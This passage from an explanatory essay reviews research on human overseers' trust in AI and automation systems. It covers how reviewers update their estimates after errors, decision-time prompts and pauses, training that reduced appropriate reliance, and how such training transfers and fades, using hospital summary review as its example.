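Her supervisor can tell the two apart by asking for her estimate before and after the first error, and again before and after a later error of similar severity. Suppose ten correct summaries between the two errors bring her estimate back to 83%. If she still counts each error five times, the second one will lower it by about 10 points. If she has a new prior with a strength of 25 and now counts each error once, it will lower it by only about 2. Her supervisor could find out how firm the new prior is by asking the questions about imagined outcomes right after the first error. If it had a strength of only 5, ten correct summaries would bring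 her estimate back to 92%.

She might also give extra weight only to the first error. The two accounts then predict the same beliefs from that point on, so the supervisor doesn't need to choose between them.

### Help at the moment of decision

Some remedies try to change how the overseer acts on her belief without changing the belief itself. The simplest is to have her commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. She then has to read the source and resolve every disagreement. But she can still defer to the AI when it's wrong. The participants in *Adjust for Trust* always answered first, and the doctors among them still switched to about a quarter of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high.

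The same experiments therefore also tested help that depended on the participant's latest trust rating. When the rating was above 8 out of 10, making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance, as did showing them reasons why the AI might be wrong. When the rating was below 5, a short explanation supporting the AI's answer led people to reject 13% to 31% fewer correct answers. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

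A further test used a real language model, though a small and old one, with 30 people in each of two groups. When trust was above 8, people without help accepted 56% of the model's wrong answers that contradicted their own, and people who saw counterarguments accepted 42%. When trust was below 5, supporting explanations reduced the rejection rate for correct answers from 65% to 44%.

A hospital that copied this design would have to keep asking reviewers for ratings, because the best of the five methods the researchers tried for estimating trust from session records had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. The trigger also depends on how high a reviewer's trust is, regardless of whether the AI deserves it. If overseer B turned his estimate of 82% into a rating of 8, he would get no help with an AI that is right only 70% of the time, while a colleague who rightly gave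 an excellent AI a 9 would be interrupted constantly. A better trigger would be a reviewer's estimate rising well above the AI's tally. Even then, the pause might work only as long as the software keeps imposing it, because it does not teach B to count failures properly.

Prompts that make everyone stop and think have mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts among people reviewing an AI's writing plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. People judged the work most accurately when the prompt addressed the AI's assumptions. "What if" prompts did worse than no prompt. Most of the differences in over-reliance between the groups could have been due to chance.

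### Practice that teaches the wrong lesson

Training can also make people rely too little on an AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They did two batches of ten reviews, giving their own answer before seeing an AI's advice. The advice was right for eight reviews in each batch. Between the batches, three of the four groups practiced "debugging" the AI on eight other reviews. These groups corrected the words it had highlighted as clues, said whether its advice was right, and immediately learned the answer. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

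The researchers hoped this would teach people when to rely on the AI. The table gives the averages for the three groups that practiced.

| Measure | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 34% | 28% |
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Accepted wrong advice after a correct first answer | 36% | 39% |

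People turned down more of the AI's good advice but accepted its bad advice about as often as before. Not all of these changes are statistically reliable, and some of the decline in reliance may be due to tiredness, since the session took about 51 minutes.

The participants also underestimated the AI, whereas the training was meant to correct overestimation. Before practice, they thought the AI had been right about 6 times in 10, when it had been right 8 times in 10. A hospital that gave this training to every reviewer, without first asking how accurate they thought the AI was, could easily give it to people who already underestimate the AI.

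Half of the advice in the practice session was wrong, compared with a fifth in the real task. A fair learner who correctly expected 80% accuracy, with a prior strength of 10, would expect 67% after the session, but the participants' estimates hardly changed. The largest change was in the group that saw the AI's worst examples first, whose average estimate fell from 6.0 to 5.6 out of 10. This group's acceptance of correct advice also fell the most, from 43% to 29%, but the differences between the three orders of examples could have been due to chance.

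Practice needs plenty of errors, because a reviewer who sees one wrong dose in 50 summaries learns little about how to recognize them. To avoid teaching a wrong error rate, the trainer can say that he picked the errors on purpose and give the AI's real rate from an audit. He should then ask the reviewer how likely the next ordinary summary is to be right. If her answer has dropped below the audited accuracy, she has mistaken the practice set for ordinary work, and he should finish with a random sample. The correction is slow, since the learner who came out at 67% would be back up to only 76% after 50 ordinary results.

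### Transfer and decay

Practice with one kind of failure may not carry over to another, even within the same system. The students who had experienced missed alarms watched for missed alarms, but accepted the wrong diagnosis as often as the other students. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on.

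This is partly sensible, since an aid can be good at one job and bad at another. It means practice with wrong doses may not help the hospital's reviewers notice a missing allergy or an invented follow-up appointment. A reviewer's general opinion of an AI may carry over slightly to a new task, as Biswas and colleagues found, but that opinion doesn't tell her where to look for errors. The hospital should include every serious kind of error in the training and test reviewers on at least one kind they have not practiced.

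It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because the spacecraft students were tested on the same day they trained with the aid. An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or in novices. Consistent with that conclusion, 18% of the trained students still missed the silent faults, but this was down from 80%, so training can be worthwhile even if it does not prevent every miss.

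How fast the effect fades should depend on what the training changed. If it only lowered a reviewer's estimate, and she learns at a constant rate of 0.10, little of that change will remain after 20 more summaries. If it taught her to give failures their full weight, the change could last much longer, but she would have few chances to use it during long runs of correct work and might slip back unnoticed. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people seemed to become less careful after a single correct task. The hospital could therefore plant errors at unpredictable intervals to keep reviewers looking, and compare their estimates before and after each real error to see whether they are discounting failures again.
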